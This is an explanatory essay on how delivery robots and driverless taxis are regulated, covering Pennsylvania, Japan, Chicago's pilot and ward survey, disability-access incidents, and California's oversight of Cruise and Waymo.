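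Cities have little say over delivery robots. Justia's *Local regulation* (2020) reproduces section 8517, under which a city may ban robots from a street or sidewalk only if it consults the operator and then finds that the robots would be a hazard there. The city may also allow them on local roads with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour. It may not otherwise regulate how they operate, which is an example of *pre-emption*, where a higher level of government takes a decision away from a lower one. Philadelphia could probably ban robots from a sidewalk too narrow for a wheelchair to pass one, but apparently could not cap their number or keep them off busy sidewalks at lunchtime just because they were a nuisance. The operator must give the city 30 days' notice before starting.

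### What pedestrian status grants

Classifying a robot as a pedestrian mainly gives its operator access to the sidewalk. Because the robot is not a vehicle, nobody has to title or register it. The code puts the shoulder of the road ahead of the sidewalk, but downtown streets usually have no shoulder.

The status also matters at crossings. Robots must follow the rules that apply to pedestrians, and drivers in Pennsylvania must yield to pedestrians in crosswalks without a working signal, so they must also yield to robots there. By contrast, in Washington, D.C., the Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device* gives robots the same rights of way as pedestrians but makes them yield to traffic.

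A robot with pedestrian status is still not a person, and the company holds the authorization and pays the fines. The bill also frees cities from any duty to make streets safe for robots, and operators cannot sue a city for damage to their machines. The robot ranks below everyone else on the sidewalk, so Marvin's assumption that she "had more rights than the robot" was correct under traffic law, though police arrested her under a different law.

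Japan's amended Road Traffic Act, in force since April 2023, takes a similar approach but is much stricter about speed. It treats a "remotely operated small vehicle" much like a pedestrian and requires it to give way to people on foot. Operators notify the prefecture's public safety commission before they begin.

| Limit | Pennsylvania | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the sidewalk | 12 mph | 6 km/h (3.7 mph) |
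| Width | 32 inches | 70 cm (28 inches) |
| Length | 42 inches | 120 cm (47 inches) |
| Height | 72 inches | 120 cm (47 inches) |

A robot travelling at Japan's speed limit for delivery robots moves about as fast as a brisk walker. At Pennsylvania's limit, it would travel 17.6 feet per second (12 mph), five times the walking speed that American engineers assume when they time pedestrian crossings.

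The United Kingdom has no comparable category. The Highways Act 1835 makes it an offense to drive a carriage on a footway, and it is unclear whether a small robot counts as one. Starship Technologies has nonetheless made deliveries in Milton Keynes since 2018, with the local council's support. The company has no clear right to use the pavement, and no specific rule requires its robots to yield to pedestrians.

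### How a robot that yields can still block the way

Suppose a delivery robot meets a woman in a wheelchair on a sidewalk five feet wide.

1. Her chair turns and changes speed differently from someone walking, and the robot's software cannot predict where she is going.
2. The software stops the robot. This is usually the safest choice, since a stationary robot cannot run into anybody.
3. The robot is now standing wherever it happened to be. One of Starship's robots is about 22 inches wide, so in the middle of the sidewalk it leaves 19 inches on each side. American accessibility standards generally call for 36 inches of clear width.
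4. Someone on foot would turn sideways or step off the curb for a moment. She can do neither, so she waits.
5. The robot's sensors still detect a person close by, which is a reason for it to stay put. Unless a remote operator steps in, she has to back up.

The robot has yielded throughout, but it is still blocking the sidewalk. If it had stopped against the edge, it would have left 38 inches, just enough for her to pass. The widest robot that Pennsylvania allows would leave only 28 inches in the same position.

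Delivery robots can also block people who walk. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, the deafblind lawyer Haben Girma describes waiting with her guide dog for a robot to detect a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was.

A robot blocking a curb ramp is a bigger problem than one blocking a sidewalk because there is often no other way up. Robots need the ramp too, so one waiting to cross the street may stop there. Someone in a wheelchair who is already crossing then has only until the signal changes to get out of the road.

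### Pittsburgh, 2019

Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in chemical engineering at the University of Pittsburgh, uses a power wheelchair. In October 2019 she was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street, when she saw a Starship robot stopped on the ramp at the far side. According to her account, published by the National Center on Disability and Journalism, the robot still had not moved when she reached the curb, and she was in the street when the light turned green for traffic. She got onto the sidewalk by climbing the curb beside the ramp, which jolts her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway up.

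She posted about it that afternoon, and The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) reported the same day that the university had halted the tests. Starship apologized the next morning and said its robots were not supposed to sit in curb ramps. By late evening, it had reviewed the robot's camera footage and issued a second statement. This one did not apologize and, according to The Pitt News, said the company was "glad to see" that she had traveled past the robot without stopping. Starship changed the robots' maps to leave more room at that intersection, and testing resumed on Friday under human supervision.

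The two accounts agree that Ackerman reached the sidewalk but conflict on whether she had to stop. Even if the footage shows what Starship said, it doesn't address her complaint that the robot occupied the ramp and she had to climb the curb. A robot's cameras can show that nobody collided with it more easily than they can show how hard it was for someone to get around it. The new maps suggest that the company thought the robot had been waiting in a bad place. The Spoon reports that another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said a Starship robot had blocked her on a sidewalk earlier that month.

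### West Hollywood, 2025

A Serve Robotics delivery robot's prediction software moved it into the path of Mark Chaney-Gay's mobility scooter, and its emergency stop then contributed to a collision. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the robot sensed a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, "which is considered its fail-safe state". Chaney-Gay was accelerating to get around the robot when it stopped, and his scooter hit it. He says the scooter has malfunctioned since.

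A sudden stop is safe for people in front of a robot but less safe for someone close behind it. Chaney-Gay also told the media company Storyful that the robot then backed into him, according to ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025). Serve denied that the robot had reversed, Suggest reports. The company said it would improve its robots' navigation, and Chaney-Gay asked it to set up an accessibility council. Within days of the collision, someone filmed a Serve robot blocking a Los Angeles fire truck that was responding to a call.

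His video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks. Some viewers accused him of staging the collision for money, and he received death threats. Ackerman had faced a milder backlash in 2019, when people told her that she was whining, since no car had hit her. Such reactions could deter others from complaining about robots, which makes low complaint figures even harder to interpret.

### What disabled pedestrians expect

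Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, over video calls of 60 to 80 minutes. They showed the participants films and pictures of robots that differed in traits such as size, speed and how they passed people, and asked how each robot would affect them. They also interviewed eight people who research or build robots, then held four workshops in which a disabled person and a roboticist designed a robot together.

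All 15 participants worried about losing space. Ten said that if a robot did not make way, they would back up, leave the sidewalk, shelter by a shop or house, cross grass or take another route. One pointed out that his wheelchair sinks into wet grass. Another said he might knock the robot over. When the researchers showed a picture of several robots together, 14 of the 15 reacted badly, and two doubted they could judge whether the gaps were wide enough.

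The researchers also asked about a robot that halts to let people pass. Three participants immediately saw that it might stop exactly where their wheelchair was heading. Turning a manual wheelchair aside takes effort and precision, so wheelchair users may still have to work to avoid a robot that has stopped for them.

They mostly asked for information and control. Nine wanted robots to announce themselves when they turned, changed speed or came near. Several wanted a sign that a robot had recognized their wheelchair. They also asked for a button or spoken command that would send the robot off the sidewalk, a way to reach its operator, and instructions for disabling it and moving it aside if it broke down. Such commands would give bystanders some of the control that users already have, but with the same drawback as a stop button for every passer-by. One participant worried that speech recognition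 would fail with some accents.

The participants were mostly reacting to pictures and films, so the study shows what disabled people fear and want but doesn't measure how often robots block them. The participants were also young for people with mobility disabilities, with an average age of 32. About 80 percent were interested in using delivery robots themselves, and some liked the idea of robots that clear snow. The roboticists said companies often deal with accessibility only after something has gone wrong. Starship's revision of its maps in Pittsburgh is an example.

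### Who gives way in practice

Few studies have yet directly observed robots among pedestrians. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul, walking alongside commercial delivery robots on weekdays from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. and talking to people they met. One site was a small, crowded area in the center, with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day and two to five robots. The other was a quieter, newly built district on the outskirts, with two to six robots. Both services had been running for more than a year, so the novelty had worn off.

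People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside first. When someone was in front of it, a robot sounded a car horn or played a recording of a woman politely asking to pass. In the center, people walked fast, looking ahead or at their phones, and often noticed the knee-high robots only at the last moment.

The robots used their horn and voice only when a person was in the way, not for a banner, a stack of boxes, a dog or another robot. This is presumably because a box cannot step aside. The robots therefore rely on people to make way, which may be difficult for someone in a wheelchair.

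The study gives better evidence of how people behave around the robots than of how much they mind them. People who worked on those streets mostly didn't mind the robots. Office workers complained that the robots were in the way as they went to lunch, and some patted them on the way back. Cheon and Shin call their findings partial because their main purpose was to present a research method, and they don't count encounters. They also studied only two sites in one city, so their findings can't establish how other companies' robots behave elsewhere. Still, the study is the best direct evidence that a horn and ordinary courtesy can be enough to give robots an effective right to the sidewalk, without the danger that cars relied on.

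Han and colleagues cite earlier observations of a pilot in an American city, where stuck robots blocked part of the sidewalk and upset dogs, and a campus study that found conflicts over walking paths and risks for cyclists. Knowing what a robot is for may also change how people treat it. For *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) had hidden operators steer two robotic trash barrels around a New York plaza. They analyzed 274 interactions and interviewed 65 individuals or groups. People judged the deployment as well as the machines, and wanted to know more about it before deciding how to behave. Pedestrians may have less reason to step aside for a delivery robot, which benefits a customer and a company, than for a trash barrel that helps keep the plaza clean.

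### The operators' case

Megan Jensen, who heads autonomous delivery operations at Uber, told PhillyVoice that robots relieve congestion in dense areas and do not need to park. Parked delivery vehicles also get in disabled people's way. In Arlington, Virginia, researchers found that 73 percent of freight and delivery vehicles parked outside authorized areas, often blocking bike lanes, fire hydrants and crosswalks, according to Scientific American. If a robot replaces a car that would have blocked a curb ramp, a wheelchair user may benefit.

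So far the robots can have only a small effect on traffic. Cuffe (2026), in *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder*, reports that Avride has about a dozen robots in Philadelphia at any time and that they average 10 trips a day each, or about 120 deliveries a day in total. Even if each delivery replaced a car trip, drivers in Center City would not notice, and bicycle couriers would have made some of the deliveries anyway. A larger fleet would replace more car trips but also put more robots on the sidewalk. Avride is already adding deliveries for the Grubhub app and the Wonder food halls.

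Delivery robots could also help people who find it hard to leave home, but for now Philadelphia's robots cannot climb stairs or enter buildings. The customer has to come outside and lift out the food, so someone who cannot manage the front steps still needs a human courier.

The argument from cautious design is more convincing. Starship's robots are about as wide as a person's shoulders and move at walking pace, and a remote operator can take over when one gets stuck, as The Spoon describes. A collision with one is likely to do less harm than a collision with a car, but it can still hurt someone. Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University who was 73 at the time, alleges that a Starship robot reversed without warning in September 2023, knocked her down and left her with permanent injuries. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* reports that she is suing the company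 for negligence and a defective product, and also accuses it of failing to yield to a pedestrian. A court has yet to test these claims.

Judging the robots' safety would require a rate, such as injuries per 100,000 trips. Pennsylvania's bill requires operators to report both accidents and trips to the state when they renew their authorization each year, but under its secrecy provisions the public can request the list of accidents and not the number of trips. Operators could publish the trip counts themselves, and a company with a good record would have good reason to. The rate would still miss most of what Ackerman and the Seoul researchers described, because operators must report only accidents that cause injury or damage, and blocking a ramp usually causes neither.

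### Disability law

The main American statute is the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), which activists used to make cities install curb ramps, as Girma recalls. Its Title II bars state and local governments from excluding disabled people from their services. In a 2002 case against Sacramento, a federal appeals court ruled that public sidewalks are such a service. Federal rules also require governments to keep accessible features usable, but allow isolated or temporary interruptions for maintenance and repairs. A robot waiting for the light to change is a temporary obstruction, but not one caused by maintenance or repairs.

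The closest precedent for holding a city liable when delivery robots block the way may be a 2014 case against Culver City, California. A vendor at an event the city had permitted put a display in front of a curb ramp, and a disabled man fell while going around it. An appeals court held that a jury could find the city liable for letting the display block the ramp. A robot company, like the vendor, is a private business using public space with official permission. But the display stayed in place, whereas a robot may leave after 30 seconds. A court might consider many short obstructions by different robots too minor or too scattered to blame on the city.

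Suing the company under the ADA looks harder. Title III covers private businesses that serve the public, such as restaurants and shops, and was written with their premises and services in mind. A person blocked by a robot on a public sidewalk is usually not a customer of the company operating it. As of late 2026, no court or regulator appears to have decided whether either part of the act applies to delivery robots. Perez sued under ordinary injury law, so that case does not raise the question.

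Liability would be especially hard to settle in Pennsylvania, where the city is largely responsible for keeping sidewalks accessible but the state decides who may run robots on them. If a wheelchair user sued Philadelphia over a blocked ramp, the city could argue that state law stops it from regulating the robots. She could respond that the same law lets the city ban them wherever it finds a hazard, and that the city never checked that ramp for one.

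## Chicago's trial of delivery robots

Chicago's city council decides whether delivery robots can use the sidewalk, whereas Pennsylvania's legislature made that decision for Philadelphia and allowed them. The council has allowed the robots only as a trial, which ends in May 2027 unless the council extends it. Thousands of residents have signed a petition to pause the trial. One alderman, the council member for one of the city's 50 wards, has kept the robots out of most of his ward after asking residents what they wanted.

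### How a two-year trial came to end in 2027

Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed a small two-year trial in July 2022. According to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022), the transportation department wanted to know whether robots could "safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". Wetli's *The Robots Are Coming* (2022) reports that the council approved the plan on September 21. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* states that the ordinance forbids companies to run delivery robots without a permit or outside the zones set in the permit rules. The Department of Business Affairs and Consumer Protection issues the permits and manages their terms jointly with the transportation department.

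Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company, made its first Chicago deliveries in December 2024, in the West Loop, River West and Fulton Market, according to Axios' *Coco the food delivery robot is now in Chicago* (2024). CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots* dates its license to November 2024. However, McDevitt (2025), in *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*, reported that Coco's permit was due to expire at the end of May 2025. If that was a two-year permit, it would have begun in 2023.

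Coco holds a two-year permit meant for businesses that fit no existing license. Such permits are supposed to be non-renewable, but in May 2025 Walter Burnett, alderman of the 27th Ward, where Coco was already operating, sponsored an ordinance to renew Coco's for two more years and let its robots carry advertising. The licensing department told McDevitt that the extension would give the company and the city more time to test the viability of Coco's business. The transportation department had asked a different question in 2022, and a delivery service can make money while still inconveniencing people on the sidewalk. The Chicago City Council's *Summary of Reports of the Committee on License and Consumer Protection* (2025) records that the ordinance passed committee on May 13. The renewal extended the permit to May 2027.

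Serve Robotics began delivering in Chicago in September 2025 from more than 100 restaurants in 14 neighborhoods, Restaurant Dive reported. Coco and Serve each had 50 robots in the city by February 2026, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). By March, Serve was sending out about 75 robots a day. WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) reports that a person always monitors Coco's robots remotely, while Serve's mostly drive themselves and get human help when needed.

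### The petition

In the summer of 2025, the Chicago father who had to dodge a robot with his family started a petition to pause the trial. Local outlets name him as Josh Robertson, though MyJoyOnline's report calls him John Roberts. He wants the two departments to publish their findings on safety and disability access, examine those findings and the robots' effect on jobs at a public hearing, and then set clear rules. The petition doesn't ask for a permanent ban.

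Robertson's petition had more than 2,350 signatures by December 8, 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), and over 3,400 by mid-February. In October 2026, CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* put the total at over 4,600. The petition therefore gained about 1,000 signatures in two months and about 1,200 in the next eight. The signers come from more than 50 ZIP codes, so the objections seem to extend well beyond Robertson's own neighborhood. But 4,600 signatures in a city of about 2.7 million people can't show what most residents think.

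### The 1st Ward says no

The 1st Ward includes parts of West Town, Wicker Park and Logan Square. At the start of 2026, Coco served a small area on its eastern side, and the alderman, Daniel La Spata, had temporarily kept Serve out, Futurism reports. Both companies wanted to cover the whole ward. La Spata held an online meeting with them and his constituents on February 2 and surveyed residents online.

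He received more than 750 responses, and nearly 84 percent of respondents strongly disagreed with the expansion. On February 10 he announced that neither company would expand further into the ward, though he would not ask Coco to leave the area it already served. Coco told CBS News that it would stay within that area.

### What an alderman's refusal is worth

La Spata's refusal appears to have no legal force of its own. As the city describes the 2022 ordinance, the permit rules set the zones, and the two departments manage those rules. The description includes no veto for an alderman. If a company had ignored him, he could not have fined it, and the departments could have acted only if their permit terms kept the company out of the ward.

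An alderman who wants a binding rule for one ward normally needs the council to pass it. For example, on the day the committee considered Coco's renewal, it also considered an ordinance from Felix Cardona of the 31st Ward to ban the sale of intoxicating hemp products in part of his ward. The council had already approved similar bans in four other wards that year, according to McDevitt. La Spata, by contrast, made his decision about the robots in a public statement.

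The refusal worked anyway, probably for two reasons. Chicago's council and departments usually defer to an alderman on matters within the ward, a long-standing custom known as aldermanic prerogative. The companies also need the council's votes to stay in Chicago after May 2027, and La Spata has one of those votes. He had a veto in practice though not formally, much as drivers in 1925 had the right of way in practice at crossings where the law favored pedestrians.

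| Who | Formal power | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| City council | Allow, extend or end the trial | Approved it in 2022 |
| Licensing department | Issue permits and, with the transportation department, manage their terms | Gave permits to Coco and Serve |
| Transportation department | Help manage the terms and assess the effect on sidewalk users | Reviews the companies' monthly reports with the licensing department |
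| Alderman of the 1st Ward | One vote on the council | Stopped expansion in his ward |
| Coco and Serve | Operate within the terms of their permits | Asked to cover the 1st Ward; Coco accepted the refusal |
| Residents | None, apart from electing the council | Signed the petition, answered surveys, filed complaints |

The refusal applied only to La Spata's ward, so the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026) overstated it in reporting that Chicago had banned the robots' expansion. In December 2026 Serve began deliveries on the South Side, where neither company had operated in February. The new area covers Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield and has more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

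The council makes the final decision, and if it does nothing, the trial ends. That default favors people who object to the robots, because the companies have to win a vote to stay. Pennsylvania's default favors the companies, because an unanswered application counts as approved.

### What 750 answers can show

La Spata's survey was *self-selected*, meaning that it was answered only by people who heard about it and cared enough to reply. Such a survey can badly misrepresent a whole population. A Chicago ward has about 55,000 residents. Suppose only 10 percent of them, or 5,500 people, strongly oppose the robots. If one in nine of these opponents and one in 400 of the other residents answer the survey, the alderman receives about 611 strongly opposed answers and 124 others. The survey then shows 83 percent strongly opposed, almost the figure La Spata got, although the true share is 10 percent.

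The true share could also be 84 percent or higher. The survey cannot distinguish between these cases, so CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed* should not have attributed the opposition in its headline to a majority of residents. The headline also named the wrong neighborhood, Lakeview East, which is not in the 1st Ward.

About 630 people strongly opposed the expansion in the survey. An alderman can reasonably give weight to that many people, especially as few seem to have written in to support the robots. But opponents may have been better organized. CBS News reports that the strongly opposed share rose to 91 percent when La Spata included responses from outside the ward. Outsiders must have been strongly opposed at a higher rate than residents, which suggests that the survey circulated among people who already disliked the robots.

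Several groups with a stake in the outcome were probably underrepresented. People who order food by robot have little reason to attend a meeting about sidewalks. Some may be disabled residents who order in because going out is difficult. Restaurants have an interest too. Staff at one Chicago restaurant told CBS News that takeout and delivery made up about 80 percent of its daily business, but that the delivery services decided whether to send a robot or a driver. Couriers who work in the ward but live elsewhere may never have heard of the survey.

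Many respondents had also not yet lived with the robots they were judging, since the robots served only the eastern edge of the ward. Experience could change their minds in either direction. Ainsley Harris of Lincoln Park told the Chicago Sun-Times that she first found the robots "kind of cute" but soured on them as more appeared on the narrow sidewalks where she walks with a stroller, a dog and a child on a bike. In Seoul, by contrast, people who worked near the robots mostly did not mind them.

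A random sample would have been a better guide. If the city wrote to randomly chosen addresses and 400 people replied, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, provided those who replied resembled those who didn't. The city could also ask whether people would accept fewer robots, or robots only at quiet hours.

### A handful of incidents, or hundreds

In 2025, Coco and Serve reported only a few safety incidents in Chicago over nearly 30,000 miles of travel on sidewalks, according to *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a *Chicago Tribune* article reprinted by Government Technology. Robertson had collected more than 350 incident reports by early December of that year, or about one for every 85 miles the robots traveled. By mid-February he had about 850.

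The two counts measure different things. Robertson's form is part of a campaign against the robots, accepts complaints about blocked sidewalks and privacy as well as collisions, and has no apparent check on whether a report is true. The companies' reports depend on what the companies notice and how they classify it. One man said he tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he had walked away with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him. Some incidents in the city's records involved damage to the robots. Coco recovered a robot from a canal in July 2025, and in December people apparently flipped over three of Serve's.

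The best-documented failures came in March 2026, when robots shattered glass panels in two bus shelters within days of each other. A Serve robot hit one in West Town, and a Coco robot hit the other in Old Town. The companies had to pay for the damage. Coco called its crash the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. Since robots from both companies failed in the same way, both designs may have trouble detecting glass. By May, Serve's newest robots in Los Angeles could recognize bus shelters, according to the Los Angeles Times.

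Mayor Brandon Johnson responded that the trial was "serving its purpose" because it showed the city what worked and what needed improvement. A trial should expose faults, but the city can describe almost any result as something learned, because in its 2022 announcements it set no limit on injuries, blocked sidewalks or complaints beyond which it would stop the trial. It also did not explain how it would find out whether a robot had replaced a car or a bicycle courier.

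In September 2026 a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots filling a sidewalk. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco said a deployment error had rerouted several robots at once as they left their station for the day. The company said it cleared them within minutes and fixed the routing. A single robot might have left room to pass.

On October 9, 2026, two customers sued Coco and Serve, alleging that the robots' cameras and laser sensors had recorded the shape of their faces and hands. Illinois law requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before collecting such data. Both companies deny collecting it. Antena 3's *Roboții livratori sunt acuzați că scanează fețele clienților* reports that the customers also say their delivery apps sent a robot when they had not chosen one. Earlier in the year, a Serve official described robot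 delivery as an option for the consumer and "not a mandate". If the customers are right, even users have less control over the robots than the companies suggest.

The city added a category for delivery robots to its 311 complaint service in December 2025, a year after Coco's first deliveries. The transportation department told WBEZ that it and the licensing department review monthly reports from the companies. The licensing department declined an interview. As of early December 2026, neither department appears to have published an evaluation or the number of trips or 311 complaints. Robertson's demand that they release their findings is reasonable, since the council will need the same information before it votes.

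### Toronto, San Francisco and Glendale

In Toronto, the push for a ban came from the city's accessibility advisory committee. *Toronto considers banning sidewalk robots* (Wessling, 2021) describes a proposed ten-year trial that would have required robots to yield to pedestrians, carry insurance and stay below 10 kilometers per hour. The committee still considered them a hazard to people with limited mobility or sight, older people and children. The proposed ban covered automated and remote-controlled machines that carry no passengers, with a fine of $150. The only operator Wessling names, Tiny Mile, withdrew its robots before the council voted and argued that its technology could improve the lives of disabled people. Toronto gave disabled residents who use the sidewalk a stronger voice than La Spata's survey did, but the ban also took away a service that other disabled residents might have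 wanted.

In December 2017, San Francisco barred delivery robots from most sidewalks and tightly restricted them elsewhere. The city issued its first permit to test deliveries in 2019, to the robot division of the delivery company Postmates. That division later became Serve.

Glendale, near Los Angeles, went from having no rules on delivery robots to a moratorium and then a trial within months. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, says the company always talks to officials before entering a city, but at a Glendale council meeting in March 2026, one member said the robots "just appeared on our streets". Other members called a ban a knee-jerk reaction and cited less traffic, cheaper delivery and possible license revenue as benefits of the robots. The city imposed a moratorium that spring.

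In September the council approved a one-year trial for two operators with 30 robots each, Butcher reported in the *Crescenta Valley Weekly*. The companies must first sign agreements with the city, which the city can cancel on 30 days' notice without proving a breach. Ardy Kassakhian, who had complained that nobody asked the city's permission and was by then mayor, voted against the trial. Elen Asatryan voted for it but wanted the companies to deal with broken-down robots faster.

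Glendale's terms fix two weaknesses of Chicago's trial. The cap on robots keeps the trial from growing while the city studies it, and the cancellation clause lets the city act before the trial expires. Neither term specifies what evidence should lead the council to cancel. California left these choices to Glendale, whereas state agencies license driverless taxis.

### Should a neighborhood decide?

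The strongest argument for letting a neighborhood decide is that its residents meet the robots every day. A ward vote gives bystanders some of the control that they lack as individuals. Residents also know which sidewalks are too narrow. If they delay the robots unnecessarily, the harm is modest because their food can still be delivered in other ways.

Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, told WBEZ that if a resident refuses all robots, the food will come by car or truck instead. Some of that traffic would be outside the ward, on streets the driver uses to get there. Nelson's argument depends on how many robot trips replace car trips. The city set out to learn this in 2022 but has not published an answer.

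A sidewalk also serves people who don't live beside it. A nurse who walks through Wicker Park to work and a wheelchair user visiting a friend there both have an interest in keeping it clear, but they can't vote in the ward. Other outsiders, such as a restaurant just across the ward boundary, may want the robots. La Spata accepted answers from other wards but based his decision on the residents' figure. The outsiders agreed with the residents this time, but if they had disagreed, he would have had to decide how much a commuter's view should count against a neighbor's.

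Neighbors can also block things that a city needs. On the night Glendale approved its robots, several residents threatened to sue over street improvements that included bicycle lanes, and the mayor suggested holding off on the lanes, which cyclists from elsewhere would also use. A rule requiring the neighbors' consent for anything new on a street would let them block bicycle lanes as well as robots.

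Ward consent also has limits when residents approve of the robots. Even if 84 percent of the 1st Ward had welcomed them, a robot parked on a curb ramp would still have stranded a wheelchair user in the road. Access to the sidewalk should not depend on whether most neighbors want delivery robots. The city is better able than a ward to guarantee that access, by requiring a minimum clear width, keeping robots off curb ramps except to cross, and setting a deadline for removing any that break down.

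With those protections in place everywhere, a ward could reasonably be allowed to restrict robots further, such as by capping their number or keeping them off its busiest blocks at lunchtime. It should have to hear from customers and regular visitors first, and the restriction should expire unless the ward renews it. La Spata's refusal was defensible as a temporary measure because the companies wanted to expand before the city had published any findings. It would be a poor basis for a permanent ban, and it does not protect Chatham or West Chesterfield, where Serve's robots arrived before the city published its findings.

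## Driverless taxis in California

In California, a city council can decide whether delivery robots use its sidewalks, but not whether driverless taxis use its streets. Two state agencies license the taxis and have approved expansions that cities opposed. One of these agencies also ordered Cruise's entire driverless fleet off the road in October 2023 and all driverless Waymos off the state's freeways in November 2026.

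### Two licenses and no local veto

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. It issues a permit if it judges that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death, and it approves the area where they may drive. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company running them may charge for rides. It leaves road safety to the DMV and mainly examines the company's passenger safety plan, which covers, for example, how a blind customer finds the right car and what the company does if someone hostile approaches the car.

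This leaves little room for local objections, as San Diego found in 2026. The DMV had approved a larger operating area for Waymo in November 2025. When Waymo asked the commission to accept an updated safety plan, the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System protested. It argued that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, that driverless taxis would hurt the taxi trade it regulates, and that cities should have a say in whether the service came to them.

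The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains why the protest failed. Protesters may point to errors in an application or a breach of earlier orders, but they may not reopen a policy the commission has settled. Staff held that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility and that local control belonged in a separate rulemaking, and they approved the plan on August 14. *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) reports that the council responded a month later with a resolution, the only measure open to it.

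The commission had earlier refused cities a veto to avoid a patchwork of local rules. A ride from San Francisco to San José passes through about a dozen cities, any of which could have used a veto to block the route. Many residents also want the service. The commission received 29 letters supporting Waymo's expansion, including from the National Federation of the Blind of California and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. State control can also hold back a city that wants driverless taxis. San José's mayor had to urge regulators to let Waymo in (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

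Still, neither agency's test fits the transit system's main complaint. A car that stops across trolley tracks may be unlikely to cause a crash and safe for its own passenger, so both agencies could give little weight to delayed trolley riders in their decisions. The DMV's new rules at least require companies to report immobilized cars every quarter, which gives the agency a record of such blockages.

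Cities keep some power over parked driverless taxis. Santa Monica ordered Waymo to stop charging cars overnight at two lots because the lights and beeping disturbed the neighbors. The city and Waymo were heading to court in the spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

### San Francisco in 2023

In 2023 Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, wanted to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had begun logging every case in which a driverless car got in its way. In January, firefighters broke a Cruise car's window to stop the car from driving over their hoses. By early August the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had counted 55 incidents that year.

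City agencies asked the commission to collect better data on blocked streets before expanding the service, and then to expand it in steps. On August 10 the commission approved both companies' applications by three votes to one. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he voted in favor because he believed the cars could make the roads safer.

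The fire department's log was also limited, because it didn't record how often human drivers block fire engines. It therefore couldn't show that driverless cars were worse. But the city was asking for a slower expansion while someone compared the two, and the commission approved the expansion without that information.

The day after the vote, about ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach neighborhood. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that within a week of that, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and one passenger went to the hospital. The collision led the DMV to ask Cruise, within about a day, to halve its fleet, and the company agreed. Earlier, 55 logged cases of interference had not delayed the vote.

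On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a downtown street, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over, so it drove about 20 more feet with the woman trapped underneath.

A driverless taxi must detect what is around and underneath it before its programmed response to a collision can protect anyone. Pulling over made this collision more harmful, although it is usually considerate after a minor collision and is what cities want from a stalled taxi. Stopping isn't always safe either, as the West Hollywood robot collision showed.

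The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had not shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. Cruise never resumed driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December of that year. The California State Assembly lists Cruise as having lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

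California had an effective arbiter once someone was badly hurt, but the state had been much less responsive to the fire department's complaints about delays.

### The freeway bar of November 2026

Waymo began selling freeway rides in California in November 2025. Six months later it paused them because its cars kept driving into construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a couple riding in a car that sped up past construction signs with police behind it. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over the fault and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

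The fix did not prevent further failures. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, in The Straits Times, reports that the next ones occurred on November 5, when three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and November 6, when another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer swerved in front of that car to slow it down.

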